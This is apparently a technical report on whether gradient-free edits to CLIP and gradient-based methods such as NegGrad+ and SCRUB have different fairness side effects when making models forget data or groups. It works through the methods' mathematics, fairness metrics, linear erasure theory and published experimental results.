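# Do gradient-free and gradient-based machine unlearning have different fairness side effects?

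## What is machine unlearning, and what counts as a fairness side effect?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if some of its training data, or one of its output categories, had never been included. Gradient-based methods train the model further, computing how a small change to each weight would change the model's error and adjusting the weights accordingly. Gradient-free methods directly edit the weights, or the vectors that represent images and words inside the model, without further training.

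Either kind of unlearning can affect more than its target. A fairness side effect, here, is a change beyond what the deletion required in how a model treats a demographic group. In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) used gradient-free edits to make the image-text model CLIP forget young women, and found that its accuracy on other groups also changed. They left open whether the gradient-based methods NegGrad+ and SCRUB have the same effect.

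Demand for machine unlearning comes largely from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the right to erasure, lets people demand that an organisation delete their personal data on any of six grounds. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (European Data Protection Board [EDPB], 2026) described it as one of the most frequently exercised data rights, though not an absolute one. Deleting the database record may not be enough, since personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, as the EDPB held in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that whether Article 17 applies to the model itself is still in dispute.

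### The target: a model that never had the data

The forget set is the training data, or the category, that the model should forget. The retain set is the rest of the training data, whose influence should stay. The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It is the standard for judging unlearning methods, because a perfect method would produce the same model.

Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so retraining yields a spread of possible models and not a single one. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, therefore define exact unlearning as a match between two probability distributions, one over the models that unlearning can return and one over the models that retraining can return. Approximate unlearning only has to keep the distance between the two below some tolerance. A popular version, borrowed from differential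 privacy, requires that for every set S of possible models

P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in S) + δ,

and that the same inequality hold with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, nobody could tell the two procedures apart by looking at the results; larger values allow more of a difference. Proofs of this kind exist mainly under restrictive assumptions such as linear models or convex losses, according to Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*. For deep networks, researchers usually retrain a model after all and compare.

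### Three tasks under one name

Suppose 500 people out of 100,000 withdraw their photographs from the training data of a model that recognises hair colour. A model retrained on the remaining photographs, the retain set, would probably still classify most of the 500 correctly, because the retain set includes every hair colour and thousands of similar photographs. Unlearning scattered examples therefore succeeds when the model does about as well on the withdrawn photographs, the forget set, as a model that never trained on them, even if both classify most of them correctly.

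Most studies pick the examples to delete uniformly at random. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, object that real requests will depend on people's characteristics and social circles. If most of the withdrawn photographs come from one demographic group, the deletion is group-skewed, even though the model's output categories are unrelated to that group.

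Class unlearning removes a whole output category. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) treats it as a special case of deletion with its own requirements, because no sign of the category may remain. For example, a model retrained without any pictures of cats has no "cat" output, so it assigns every cat picture to another category and its accuracy on cats is zero.

The remaining task is to suppress a concept or a group in a model whose training data is unavailable. Alkhatib and colleagues note that owners of deployed models often no longer have full access to the original data. Outside researchers may never have had it. It is also hard to list the training examples that taught a model what "young woman" means. Suppression targets the model's behaviour instead, and it can intervene at almost any point. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, sorts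 such methods by whether they act on the input, the hidden state or the output scores.

Yoon and colleagues would not call this last task "unlearning", a word they would reserve for deleting a precisely specified set of data. The word is now used more broadly, but their distinction has practical importance for fairness research. Without a specified forget set, there is no retrained reference, and so no agreed answer to how the other groups should fare afterwards. The CLIP experiment had no such set, because it removed a label from a classifier but no images from CLIP's training data.

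Their experiment also differs from most fairness studies in how it defines a group. CLIP could give "young woman" as an answer, whereas in the hair-colour example, being a young woman is a fact about the person in the photograph and the model predicts something else. We would need a reason to think that results from one setup apply to the other.

### The families of methods

The most direct method is to retrain on the retain set, which is exact but takes a lot of compute. Sharded training, known as SISA, reduces the compute needed. The developer splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions. When someone's data must be deleted, only the model trained on the part containing it needs retraining. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny credits SISA with a speed-up of about ten times on deep networks. However, the developer must plan for deletion from the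 start, and *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) lists storage, training and architectural overhead as drawbacks of all exact methods.

Gradient-based methods start from the trained model. The simplest, gradient ascent, takes training steps that raise the loss on the forget set. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage. In work on language models, the same idea is called gradient difference. SCRUB trains a student model to move away from the original on the forget set while staying close to it on the retain set. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) adds a variant that removes the part of each update that would disturb the retain set.

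*Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) notes that such step-by-step methods have no closed formula linking the path of the updates to the data or to the resulting change in predictions. To assess fairness, one therefore generally has to run the method and measure its effect on each group.

The effects of gradient-free methods are easier to predict. Typical edits either set a text label's vector to zero or apply a projection, which removes a vector's component along a chosen direction. Before making the edit, anyone who has the vectors can calculate which images will change label.

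Several methods don't fit neatly into either family. Selective Synaptic Dampening uses gradients to estimate how much each weight matters to the training set and to the forget set, a measure called Fisher information. It then shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set, without taking any training steps. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (Oesterling, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a single Newton step, which combines the gradient with the curvature of the loss to move the weights close to the retrained solution.

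Other hybrids do the opposite. They choose a geometric target, such as activations with one direction projected out, and then train the model towards it. LUNAR, a method for language models, is close to this group. It redirects the internal activations of forget-set prompts towards a region associated with the model being unable to answer. "Without retraining" therefore doesn't mean the same as "without gradients", and anyone comparing the two families has to say where they put the methods in between.

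### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. To build a classifier, one writes a short description for each label, such as "a photo of an old man", and encodes it. The classifier gives an image the label whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector, meaning the smallest angle to it. This classifier is called zero-shot because it received no training examples for the task.

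In work on unlearning, "zero-shot" can also mean that the method has no access to the original training data. The two senses are independent. Gradient-based training on a full set of images could make a zero-shot classifier forget, and an ordinary classifier could unlearn without its original data by training on synthetic examples. Haruna and colleagues use "zero-shot unlearning" in a third sense, for edits that involve no gradient-based retraining, although one of their methods needs images of the forgotten and retained groups to compute its edit. The term alone therefore does not show whether a method is gradient-free or gradient-based.

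### Measuring fairness

A hypothetical model approves or rejects loan applications from two groups, A and B, of 100 people each. After unlearning, its decisions change for group B but not for group A.

| | Group A | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants approved | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| Unqualified applicants approved | 8 of 40 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
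| All applicants approved | 56% | 38% | 24% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The last row shows per-group accuracy, which is the share of correct decisions within each group. It is the same throughout, so nothing has changed by this measure.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of a given prediction across groups, regardless of the true answers. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, uses this standard definition. The gap in these rates is 18 percentage points before unlearning and 32 after.

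Equalized odds requires that qualified applicants have the same chance of approval in both groups (equal true-positive rates), and that unqualified applicants do too (equal false-positive rates). Oesterling and colleagues measure departures from it by averaging the gaps in these two rates. Both gaps are zero before unlearning and about 23 and 10 points afterwards, for an average of about 17. Group B's qualified applicants now fare much worse, but accuracy doesn't reflect this because the model also wrongly approves fewer of the group's unqualified applicants.

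The "demographic parity gap" that Haruna and colleagues report is a gap in per-group accuracy, not demographic parity in this sense. They compute how often the classifier correctly recognises members of each group and subtract the lowest rate from the highest. On the invented figures, this gap would be zero before and after unlearning. The standard measure would make little sense for their task, because a classifier whose labels are the groups themselves should predict "young woman" at very different rates for young women and old men.

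Privacy needs another kind of test, such as membership inference, which tries to determine whether given data was used to train a model. It typically relies on the model's confidence, which tends to be higher for examples it was trained on. The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks a developer might test a model against. After unlearning, it can indicate whether traces of the forget set remain.

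### Three side effects and two comparisons

Unlearning can make a model more or less accurate for the groups it was supposed to retain. It can also cause the model to give members of the forgotten group new labels, which matters most in class unlearning and in suppression, where their old label is gone. It can leave people's privacy unevenly protected if membership inference still works on one group's deleted data but no longer on another's. None of these effects implies the others, so a study that measures only one may miss the rest.

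For retained groups, comparing the unlearned model with the original shows what people will experience when the new model replaces the old, but not what caused the change. For example, if accuracy on older women is 80% in the original model, 74% in the retrained reference and 73% after unlearning, six of the seven points lost come from removing the data and would be lost under any faithful method. The other point comes from the unlearning method. If the unlearned model instead stayed at 80%, it would look harmless compared with the original, but it would be six points away from the retrained reference, perhaps because the forget set still influences it. Since retraining is random, one retrained model is not enough to establish differences this small. Oesterling and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported results for the original and retrained models alongside those for unlearning.

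Giving images from the forgotten class new labels is a fault only if those labels differ from the retrained model's, because that model has to relabel the class too. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that existing methods account for the probability of the forgotten class but not for how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. This spread differs enough from a retrained model's that a membership inference attack on the neighbouring classes can exploit it. The original model is still needed to show which label each image had before unlearning.

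For privacy, the original model is used to measure each group's exposure before deletion, which may already be unequal. The retrained model provides the floor. It never trained on the forget set, so any apparent attack success against it comes from how typical or unusual the data is, not from memorization. The measurement should also include people who never asked for deletion. Cianfarani and Cohen cite an experiment in which Carlini and colleagues removed the training examples most vulnerable to membership inference and found that other examples became more vulnerable. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also applies membership inference beyond the forget set.

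Alkhatib and colleagues reject the retrained model as a gold standard because a model can produce unwanted output about data it never trained on, so resembling a retrained model does not guarantee good behaviour. It does not guarantee fairness either. A model retrained without most of a group's data may serve that group badly, and a method that copies it perfectly will copy the harm. This report uses the retrained model as a reference, not as an ideal, to separate harm caused by the deletion from harm caused by the method, since a comparison between gradient-free and gradient-based unlearning is about the method. Haruna and colleagues do not make this separation for CLIP. They call a retrained baseline "not applicable" to their edits and compare only with the original model, so their figures cannot be used to tell how much of the shift would also have appeared in a CLIP trained without pictures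 of young women.

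## How do gradient-free methods make a model forget?

The three edits that Haruna and colleagues tested change a small classifier built from CLIP's outputs, but not CLIP's own weights. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, describes the model's text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier from written labels. In Haruna and colleagues' experiment, the labels were "a photo of a young woman" and the matching phrases for young men, old women and old men.

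Haruna and colleagues rescale every vector to length one, so the cosine similarity between an image vector x and a label vector w is just their dot product:

score = x · w.

The classifier consists entirely of the four label vectors, each with 512 or 768 numbers depending on the version of CLIP, so changing one vector can immediately change the classifier's answers.

### Prompt Erasure

Prompt Erasure replaces the vector f of the forgotten label with zeros:

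f → 0.

Every image now has a score of zero for "young woman". Here are invented scores for one photograph of a young woman:

| | Young woman | Old woman | Young man | Old man | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | Young woman |
| After | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | Old woman |

The other three scores have not changed, so the photograph receives the label that previously ranked second. The same happens to every image that CLIP had labeled "young woman", so the new label varies from image to image. If an image's second-highest score was for "young man", CLIP now labels it "young man".

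Images that already had a different label keep it, because their highest score is still the highest. Prompt Erasure therefore cannot lower the classifier's accuracy on a retained group, and can raise it only by correcting the original classifier's mistakes. For example, an old woman whom CLIP had mislabelled as a young woman now gets her second-ranked label, which may be correct.

Haruna and colleagues say that the edit guarantees zero accuracy on the forgotten group. This is true only if at least one of the remaining scores is positive. Cosine similarity can go as low as −1, so if all three remaining scores were negative, zero would be the highest score and the answer would still be "young woman". They observed no such case, and deleting the label from the list of possible answers would rule it out.

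They also call Prompt Erasure the zero-shot analogue of gradient ascent because both are aggressive, but the analogy is loose. Gradient ascent changes weights that all the labels depend on, so it can alter any image's score for any label. Prompt Erasure alters one score per image and leaves the image encoder unchanged, and anyone with a copy of CLIP can encode the deleted phrase again. We therefore can't assume that gradient ascent would give people the same new labels.

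*Pre-Forgettable Models* (2025) describes a system designed for this kind of deletion. Its developers train a separate prompt vector for each class while keeping the encoder frozen, then remove a class by deleting its prompt. Each prompt holds what the system learned about its class during training, whereas a CLIP label vector is only the encoder's output for a phrase.

### Prompt Reweighting

Prompt Reweighting also sets the forgotten label's vector to zero, but first adds a share of it to each remaining label:

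w → normalise(w + α p f).

Here "normalise" means rescaling to length one, α sets the overall size of the addition (Haruna and colleagues use 1), and p is the share that goes to this particular label. The shares add up to one and favour labels that resemble the forgotten one. If c is the cosine similarity between a remaining label and f, its share is

p = exp(c/τ) / (sum of exp(c/τ) over the remaining labels).

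The temperature τ, set to 0.07 in the experiment, controls how strongly the closest label dominates. Suppose "young woman" has a similarity of 0.90 to "old woman", 0.85 to "young man" and 0.80 to "old man". Their shares are then 58%, 28% and 14%. After the addition, the similarity between the "old woman" vector and the deleted vector rises from 0.90 to 0.96, so the "old woman" label partly describes young women.

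Since all three remaining labels move by different amounts, CLIP's prediction for an image can change even if CLIP had not labeled it a young woman before the edit. Unlike Prompt Erasure, this edit can make CLIP mislabel people in a retained group whom it had labeled correctly, as happened to some young men in the CLIP experiment.

Prompt Reweighting uses no images, although Haruna and colleagues compare it to fine-tuning on the retain set. The similarity of the four phrases determines the shares, whether or not the people in the photographs resemble each other in the same way.

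### Refusal Vector

The third edit does use images. Its name comes from work on language models that traced their refusals to a single direction in the models' internal activations. For CLIP, Haruna and colleagues compute the mean vector of the young women's images, m_F, and the mean vector of all the other images, m_R. The direction from one to the other is

v = normalise(m_F − m_R).

They then remove each image's component along v:

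x → normalise(x − (x · v)v).

The dot product x · v measures how far the image lies along v, and the subtraction makes it zero. The same projection is applied to the four label vectors.

This edit moves every image, so it can change the answers for all four groups. It also leaves "young woman" among the possible answers.

The direction v captures how young women differ from the average of everyone else, and some of that difference may not be specific to young women. The experiment used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and about 80% of the retained images in its test set show men. If m_R is a plain average over those images, v will contain much of the general difference between women and men, so removing v will also make it harder to tell old women from old men.

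### Why a stronger projection can restore the original model

Haruna and colleagues also varied the projection strength from 0 to 3. Forgetting peaked at a strength of 1 and then weakened, which they describe as the projection overshooting and partially restoring the original geometry. They give no formula for this, so the following derivation is this report's own. It assumes that the strength s multiplies the component subtracted from both images and labels.

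Split each vector into a part along v and a part perpendicular to it:

x = a v + x′ and w = b v + w′.

The original score is ab + x′ · w′, where ab is the contribution of direction v. Subtracting s times the component along v leaves (1 − s)a of it in the image and (1 − s)b in the label. The new score, before rescaling, is

(1 − s)² ab + x′ · w′.

At s = 1, the contribution of v disappears. At s = 2, the multiplier is (−1)² = 1, so the score is the same as before the edit. At s = 3, the multiplier is (−2)² = 4, so the edit quadruples the contribution it was supposed to remove.

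For the photograph in the earlier example, let a = 0.2, and let b be 0.20 for "young woman", 0.05 for "old woman", −0.05 for "young man" and −0.10 for "old man". The scores before rescaling are:

| Strength s | Multiplier (1 − s)² | Young woman | Old woman | Young man | Old man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
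| 3 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The model classifies the photograph as an old woman at strength 1, as a young woman again at strength 2, and as a young woman by a much wider margin at strength 3.

Rescaling the edited vectors preserves this pattern because their lengths also depend on s only through (1 − s)², so strengths of 0.5 and 1.5 produce identical answers. At s = 2, the edit reflects every vector across the hyperplane perpendicular to v. This preserves all lengths and angles, so the restoration should be complete. Editing only the images would have made the multiplier 1 − s, and a strength of 2 would have reversed the contribution instead of restoring it.

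Editing both sides would cause the same reversal for any direction in any model, so the reversal is not evidence about how CLIP represents young women.

### What a projection can guarantee

Even at its most effective strength, Refusal Vector left most young women with their old label. Haruna and colleagues attribute this to the closeness of the two means, which have a cosine similarity of 0.929. They say perfect linear erasure requires the forget and retain directions to be orthogonal (at right angles), citing a theorem in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), but the theorem doesn't require this.

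Belrose and colleagues use the term "linear guardedness" for when a set of vectors doesn't help a linear predictor identify an attribute, such as gender. Vectors meet this standard if no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than one that always gives the same output. This must hold for every convex loss function, including the usual ones for training classifiers. They proved that vectors meet the standard if and only if every group defined by the attribute has the same mean vector.

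Equal means are enough because a linear predictor's average output for a group is the same as its output at the group's mean. With a convex loss, replacing the varied outputs within a group with their average never raises the expected loss. If all the groups share a mean, this average is the same for everyone, so a constant predictor does at least as well as any linear one. Conversely, if the means differ, a linear predictor can use the difference.

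The condition applies to the means after the edit, so the angle between the original means is irrelevant. For example, two groups with means (1, 0.4) and (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of about 0.93, as in CLIP. The means differ only in the second coordinate, so setting it to zero gives both groups a mean of (1, 0), which satisfies the condition exactly. Belrose and colleagues confirm that projecting out the difference between two means always achieves linear guardedness.

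Refusal Vector applies this projection to the image vectors, then rescales them to length one. An image with a large component along v loses more of its length in the projection, so rescaling stretches it more. If such images are more common in one group, the two means can differ again. The means are therefore guaranteed to match only before rescaling, and only for the images used to compute them.

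Linear guardedness also does not require zero accuracy on the forgotten group. A classifier that labels every image "young woman" reveals nothing about which images show young women, yet its accuracy on young women is 100%. After the projection but before rescaling, young women and the retained images have the same average score for each label. If "young woman" still scores highest for most images, most young women will keep that label. Refusal Vector's incomplete forgetting is therefore not evidence that erasure is geometrically impossible in CLIP.

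The projection matches the mean for young women to the mean for everyone else combined, but old women, young men and old men can still have different means, so it doesn't make the four groups indistinguishable. Erasing all linear information about four groups can require removing up to three directions. Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech categories from a language model's vectors.

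The paper's own method, also called LEACE, achieves linear guardedness with the smallest possible average squared change to the vectors. In one of the paper's examples, the vectors have two features. The first is randomly +1 or −1, and the second is the first plus the attribute to be erased. Setting the second feature to zero erases the attribute but also discards that feature's information about the first. Replacing the second feature with a copy of the first also erases the attribute, with an average squared change of 1 instead of 2.

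Even perfect linear erasure does not ensure equal treatment. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the vectors that the language model BERT produced for short biographies, and predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in the true-positive rate fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But the gap rose to 0.158 when they refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors.

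An attribute can also remain detectable within subgroups after it is erased. Suppose gender and hair colour are correlated in a dataset, and we erase gender using the means for all women and all men. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that the edited vectors must either lose all linear information about hair colour or still reveal gender among people with the same hair colour. They tested four vision models on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes and found this kind of leakage after LEACE in all four. They also note that nonlinear predictors may recover an attribute even when linear ones cannot. An audit that uses a single linear test on the whole population can miss both problems.

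### Removing a class from a network's weights

The CLIP edits act on a model's outputs, but *Deep Unlearning* (Kodge, Saha and Roy, 2023) uses projection to change the weights of an ordinary image classifier. The method removes a whole class, such as "cat", in a single update.

They begin by running a small sample of cat pictures and a small sample of retained pictures through the network, recording the activations that enter each layer. For each sample and layer, a singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the variation in the activations they explain. A direction that explains a share p of the variation receives the importance

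λ = αp / (1 + (α − 1)p).

The importance equals p when the adjustable setting α is 1, and approaches one as α increases. The best values of α for removing cats from one network were 100 for the retained sample and 3 for the cats. With these values, a direction that explains 20% of the variation would have an importance of 0.96 if it came from the retained sample and 0.43 if it came from the cats.

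The weighted directions form two matrices, P_f for the forgotten class and P_r for the retained classes. The part to remove is

P_dis = P_f(I − P_r),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. In the simple case where both samples share a direction, the edit removes a fraction λ_f(1 − λ_r) of it. If the direction's importance is 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for the other classes, 81% of it goes. If its importance is 0.9 for both, only 9% goes. Features specific to cats therefore shrink, while features that cats share with dogs mostly survive.

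Finally, they multiply the layer's weights θ by the complement of this matrix:

θ → θ(I − P_dis)ᵀ.

This permanently changes the network and has the same effect as subtracting the cat-specific part of the activations before they enter the layer. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the method needed only about 1,500 images. It reduced a vision transformer's accuracy on the forgotten class to 0.2%, while accuracy on the retained classes fell from 80.0% to 78.5%.

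The method takes no gradient steps, but it does involve a search. Kodge and colleagues try many pairs of α values and keep the edited network with the highest value of

retained accuracy × (1 − forgotten accuracy),

with both accuracies as fractions. Retained accuracy here is an average over all the remaining classes. With nine equally common classes, a loss of nine percentage points in one of them lowers the average by only one point. The search can therefore settle on a network whose losses fall almost entirely on one class.

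The choice of retained pictures may also cause uneven harm. If the sample leaves out a class that resembles the forgotten one, P_r may not protect the features the two classes share. Kodge and colleagues found this when they made a model forget cats using a retained sample without dogs.

The method also assumes that the forgotten and retained examples produce clearly different activations. This is reasonable when the model forgets a whole class, but Kodge and colleagues say the method would need changes to forget a random subset of the training data. It is therefore not ready to handle 500 people withdrawing their photographs from a hair-colour model. A group-skewed deletion falls between these two cases, because the withdrawn photographs have something in common but belong to the same output categories as the rest.

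Kodge and colleagues warn that crude edits can do well on accuracy tests for forgetting. For example, a developer could give the forgotten class a large negative bias so that the model never predicts it, even though information about the class remains in the weights. The same objection applies to Prompt Erasure.

### Methods that combine projection and gradients

A projection applied to a network's outputs can also serve as a training target. In *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning*, Pathak and Das (2026) compute a direction for the class to be forgotten and project it out of the network's features. They note that this alone blocks the output but leaves the weights unchanged, so they train the last layers for three epochs to produce features with no component along that direction, while also training on the retained classes to preserve accuracy.

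Their direction points, after some smoothing, to the mean of the forgotten class rather than along the difference between two means. They assume that retained examples have almost no component along this direction. Similar means would break this assumption. At a cosine similarity of 0.929, as in CLIP, projecting out the forgotten class's mean would shrink the retained mean to 37% of its length.

Projection can also restrict the training steps. In *Machine Unlearning via Null Space Calibration*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) train the network to give each forgotten example a new label, the highest-scoring class other than the forgotten one. Prompt Erasure relabels images the same way, but here the developers chose that outcome as a training target. Before each update, they remove the part of the gradient that would most affect the retained classes. In *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy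 Adversarial Data Generation*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapt the approach to work without the retained data. They alter forgotten images slightly until the network assigns them to other classes, then use the results in place of the missing data.

Cai, Tan and Asif (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, edit CLIP's encoders, for example to make the model forget a celebrity's identity. They compute the gradients of a forget loss and a retain loss only once. They then select a layer where the forget gradient is large relative to the weights and points in a different direction from the retain gradient, and search for how far to move that layer's weights along the forget gradient. Like Kodge and colleagues' method, this one changes the weights once, but it uses a gradient to determine the direction of the change.

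## How do NegGrad+ and SCRUB make a model forget?

NegGrad+ and SCRUB both grew out of plain gradient ascent, and much of their design serves to limit the damage it does.

### Plain gradient ascent

The usual training loss for a classifier, the cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Ordinary training lowers this loss in small steps. Gradient ascent steps in the opposite direction for the forget set:

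w → w + ε g_f.

Here w denotes the model's weights, g_f is the gradient of the average loss on the forget set, and the learning rate ε sets the step size. The aim is to "undo" the network's training on this data, according to *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2023).

Gradient ascent doesn't slow down by itself as ordinary training does. The gradient on the correct label's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. In ordinary training the gradient shrinks as p approaches one, but in gradient ascent p approaches zero, so the gradient approaches its maximum and the loss can rise without limit. When the database researchers applied gradient ascent to a network that generates synthetic records, the gradients exploded even with very small learning rates and very few steps.

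Gradient ascent also does nothing to protect the retain set. A small step changes the loss on a retained example by approximately

ε (g_f · g_r),

where g_r is the gradient for that example. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the dot product is positive and the model gets worse on the retained example too. If they are perpendicular, its loss hardly changes. Similar examples tend to have similar gradients, which is why Kurmanji and colleagues warn of damage to retained data that resembles the deleted data.

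### NegGrad+

NegGrad+ trains on both sets at once, minimising

β × (average loss on the retain set) − (1 − β) × (average loss on the forget set).

The mixing weight β ranges from 0, which leaves only gradient ascent on the forget set, to 1, which leaves only ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set.

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) introduced both NegGrad+ and SCRUB in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*. They found that fine-tuning alone makes a model forget very little. After they fine-tuned an image classifier for ten epochs (passes through the data) on nine of its ten classes, it still classified every training image of the missing class correctly. For NegGrad+, they set β to 0.95 in small experiments and 0.9999 in larger ones, because training quickly exploded at low values.

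The formula averages over each set, so the weight on a single image also depends on the size of its set. These researchers trained on 40,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. If the forget set is a whole class of 4,000 images, each retained image has about 1,100 times the weight of a forgotten one when β = 0.9999. If the forget set is 100 images, the same β gives each retained image only 25 times the weight.

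Some implementations of NegGrad+ use a single weighted loss, but *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) describes a version that alternates between ascent steps on the forget set and descent steps on the retain set, always finishing on the retain set. Two studies that report results for "NegGrad+" may therefore have run different procedures.

### SCRUB

SCRUB uses two copies of the trained model. The teacher stays fixed while the student trains. The distance between their answers for an example x is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

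d(x) = sum over labels k of p_k log(p_k / q_k),

where p_k is the teacher's probability for label k and q_k is the student's. If the teacher gives a photograph 90% for "cat", 8% for "dog" and 2% for "horse", and the student gives the same percentages, the distance is zero. If the student moves to 30%, 60% and 10%, the distance is about 0.8.

The student minimises

α × (average d on the retain set) + γ × (average cross-entropy on the retain set) − (average d on the forget set).

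The α term keeps the student's outputs close to the teacher's on retained data, and the γ term trains the student to predict the correct labels on that data. Because of the minus sign, training moves the student's outputs away from the teacher's on the forget set. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses the same losses for language models.

SCRUB's forget term moves the student away from whatever the teacher predicted, regardless of the recorded label, while NegGrad+ always lowers the probability of that label. In practice the two are often close, because a teacher that has fitted its training data gives the recorded label a probability near one. In that case, d is roughly −log q for that label, which is the same loss that NegGrad+ raises. The methods differ more on the retain set, where SCRUB also preserves the teacher's full set of probabilities, and in the order of their training steps.

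### The training loop

Minimising the whole objective at once made the loss oscillate, because the steps for the two sets interfered with each other. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore train on them in turn:

1. In a forget step, the student makes one pass through the forget set, increasing its distance from the teacher.
2. In a retain step, it makes one pass through the retain set, reducing the α and γ terms.
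3. The two steps alternate until the student has completed a preset number of forget steps.
4. Any remaining steps are retain steps, which repair damage to the retained data.

One experiment used two forget steps and three retain steps to remove one CIFAR-10 class from ResNet-18, a standard image network. At the batch sizes used, this comes to about 16 weight updates on the forget set and 850 on the retain set. Because forgetting depends on so few updates, adding or removing one forget step can make a large difference.

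Their tests of the loop show how easily it can lose the balance between forgetting and retention. Forget steps alone also ruined accuracy on the retained data. With too few forget steps, the student's error on the forget set rose, then fell again as the retain steps continued. Without the extra retain steps at the end, the student never forgot well and retained well at the same point in training. The weights α and γ mattered less, with retain error staying low for values from 0.1 to 3. But the researchers chose the batch sizes and the numbers of forget and retain steps separately for each experiment, aiming for a high forget error without harming accuracy elsewhere.

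### Rewinding for privacy

A very high error on deleted data can breach privacy. If a model fails on someone's photographs far more often than on similar photographs it has never seen, an attacker can infer that the person asked for deletion. SCRUB+R, a variant of SCRUB, addresses this by saving the student after every epoch and choosing one of the saved versions afterwards.

To choose, the developer needs to estimate how often a model that never trained on the forget set would misclassify it. Retraining without the forget set would provide this estimate, but unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. SCRUB+R instead uses the final student's error on held-out images with the same distribution as the forget set. If the forget set contains only cats, the held-out images must all be cats. The developer then "rewinds" to the saved version whose error on the forget set is closest to this estimate.

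When the deleted images are skewed toward one demographic group, the held-out images would need the same demographic mix, or the target could be wrong for that group. Rewinding also cannot help when training stopped too early. Kurmanji and colleagues acknowledge that their tuning sometimes ends with too low a forget error, in which case there may be no saved version that has forgotten enough.

### The 2023 experiments

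The original experiments used CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, a dataset of ten celebrities' faces in which each celebrity is a class. The researchers ran each experiment with three random seeds, using ResNet-18 and a smaller network, All-CNN. They argued that what counts as successful forgetting depends on the application, and they tested three applications.

In "removing biases", the goal is the highest possible error on the forget set. Despite the name, the experiments did not involve demographic bias. The researchers deleted either a whole class or 100 images from one class, and did not report accuracy by demographic group. These are the results for ResNet-18, with error on the forget set first and error on test images in brackets:

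| Deletion | Retrained | NegGrad+ | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, whole class | 100% (14.7%) | 91.3% (17.8%) | 100% (15.7%) |
| CIFAR-10, 100 images | 29.7% (17.4%) | 53.7% (22.7%) | 70.3% (18.0%) |
| Lacuna-10, whole class | 99.8% (2.9%) | 14.9% (3.4%) | 100% (3.7%) |
| Lacuna-10, 100 images | 1.0% (2.7%) | 13.0% (4.7%) | 4.7% (3.0%) |

SCRUB removed whole classes more reliably than NegGrad+. On Lacuna-10, the network still recognised 85% of the training photographs of the celebrity that NegGrad+ was supposed to make it forget, although the same settings had worked fairly well on CIFAR-10. One reason may be that Lacuna-10 has about an eighth as many training images, so the same number of epochs involves fewer updates.

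A high forget error on the 100 CIFAR-10 images counts as success if the goal is "removing biases", but not if the goal is to match the retrained reference model. SCRUB's forget error was 41 percentage points above the reference, and NegGrad+'s was 24 points above. On All-CNN, SCRUB was the closer of the two, at 4 points above the reference compared with 20 for NegGrad+.

To test "resolving confusion", the researchers took small five-class versions of the datasets and swapped the labels of 50 images from each of two classes. They trained a network on the result, then made it forget the mislabelled images. On CIFAR, ResNet-18 confused the two classes 92 times in 200 test images before unlearning, 69 times after NegGrad+ and about 20 times after SCRUB. A retrained network confused them 18 times.

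NegGrad+ gave very different results from run to run in this experiment. Its forget error averaged 12.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 21.9. Three percentages can have this average and standard deviation only if two are zero and the third is 38, so in two runs the network still gave every mislabelled image its wrong label.

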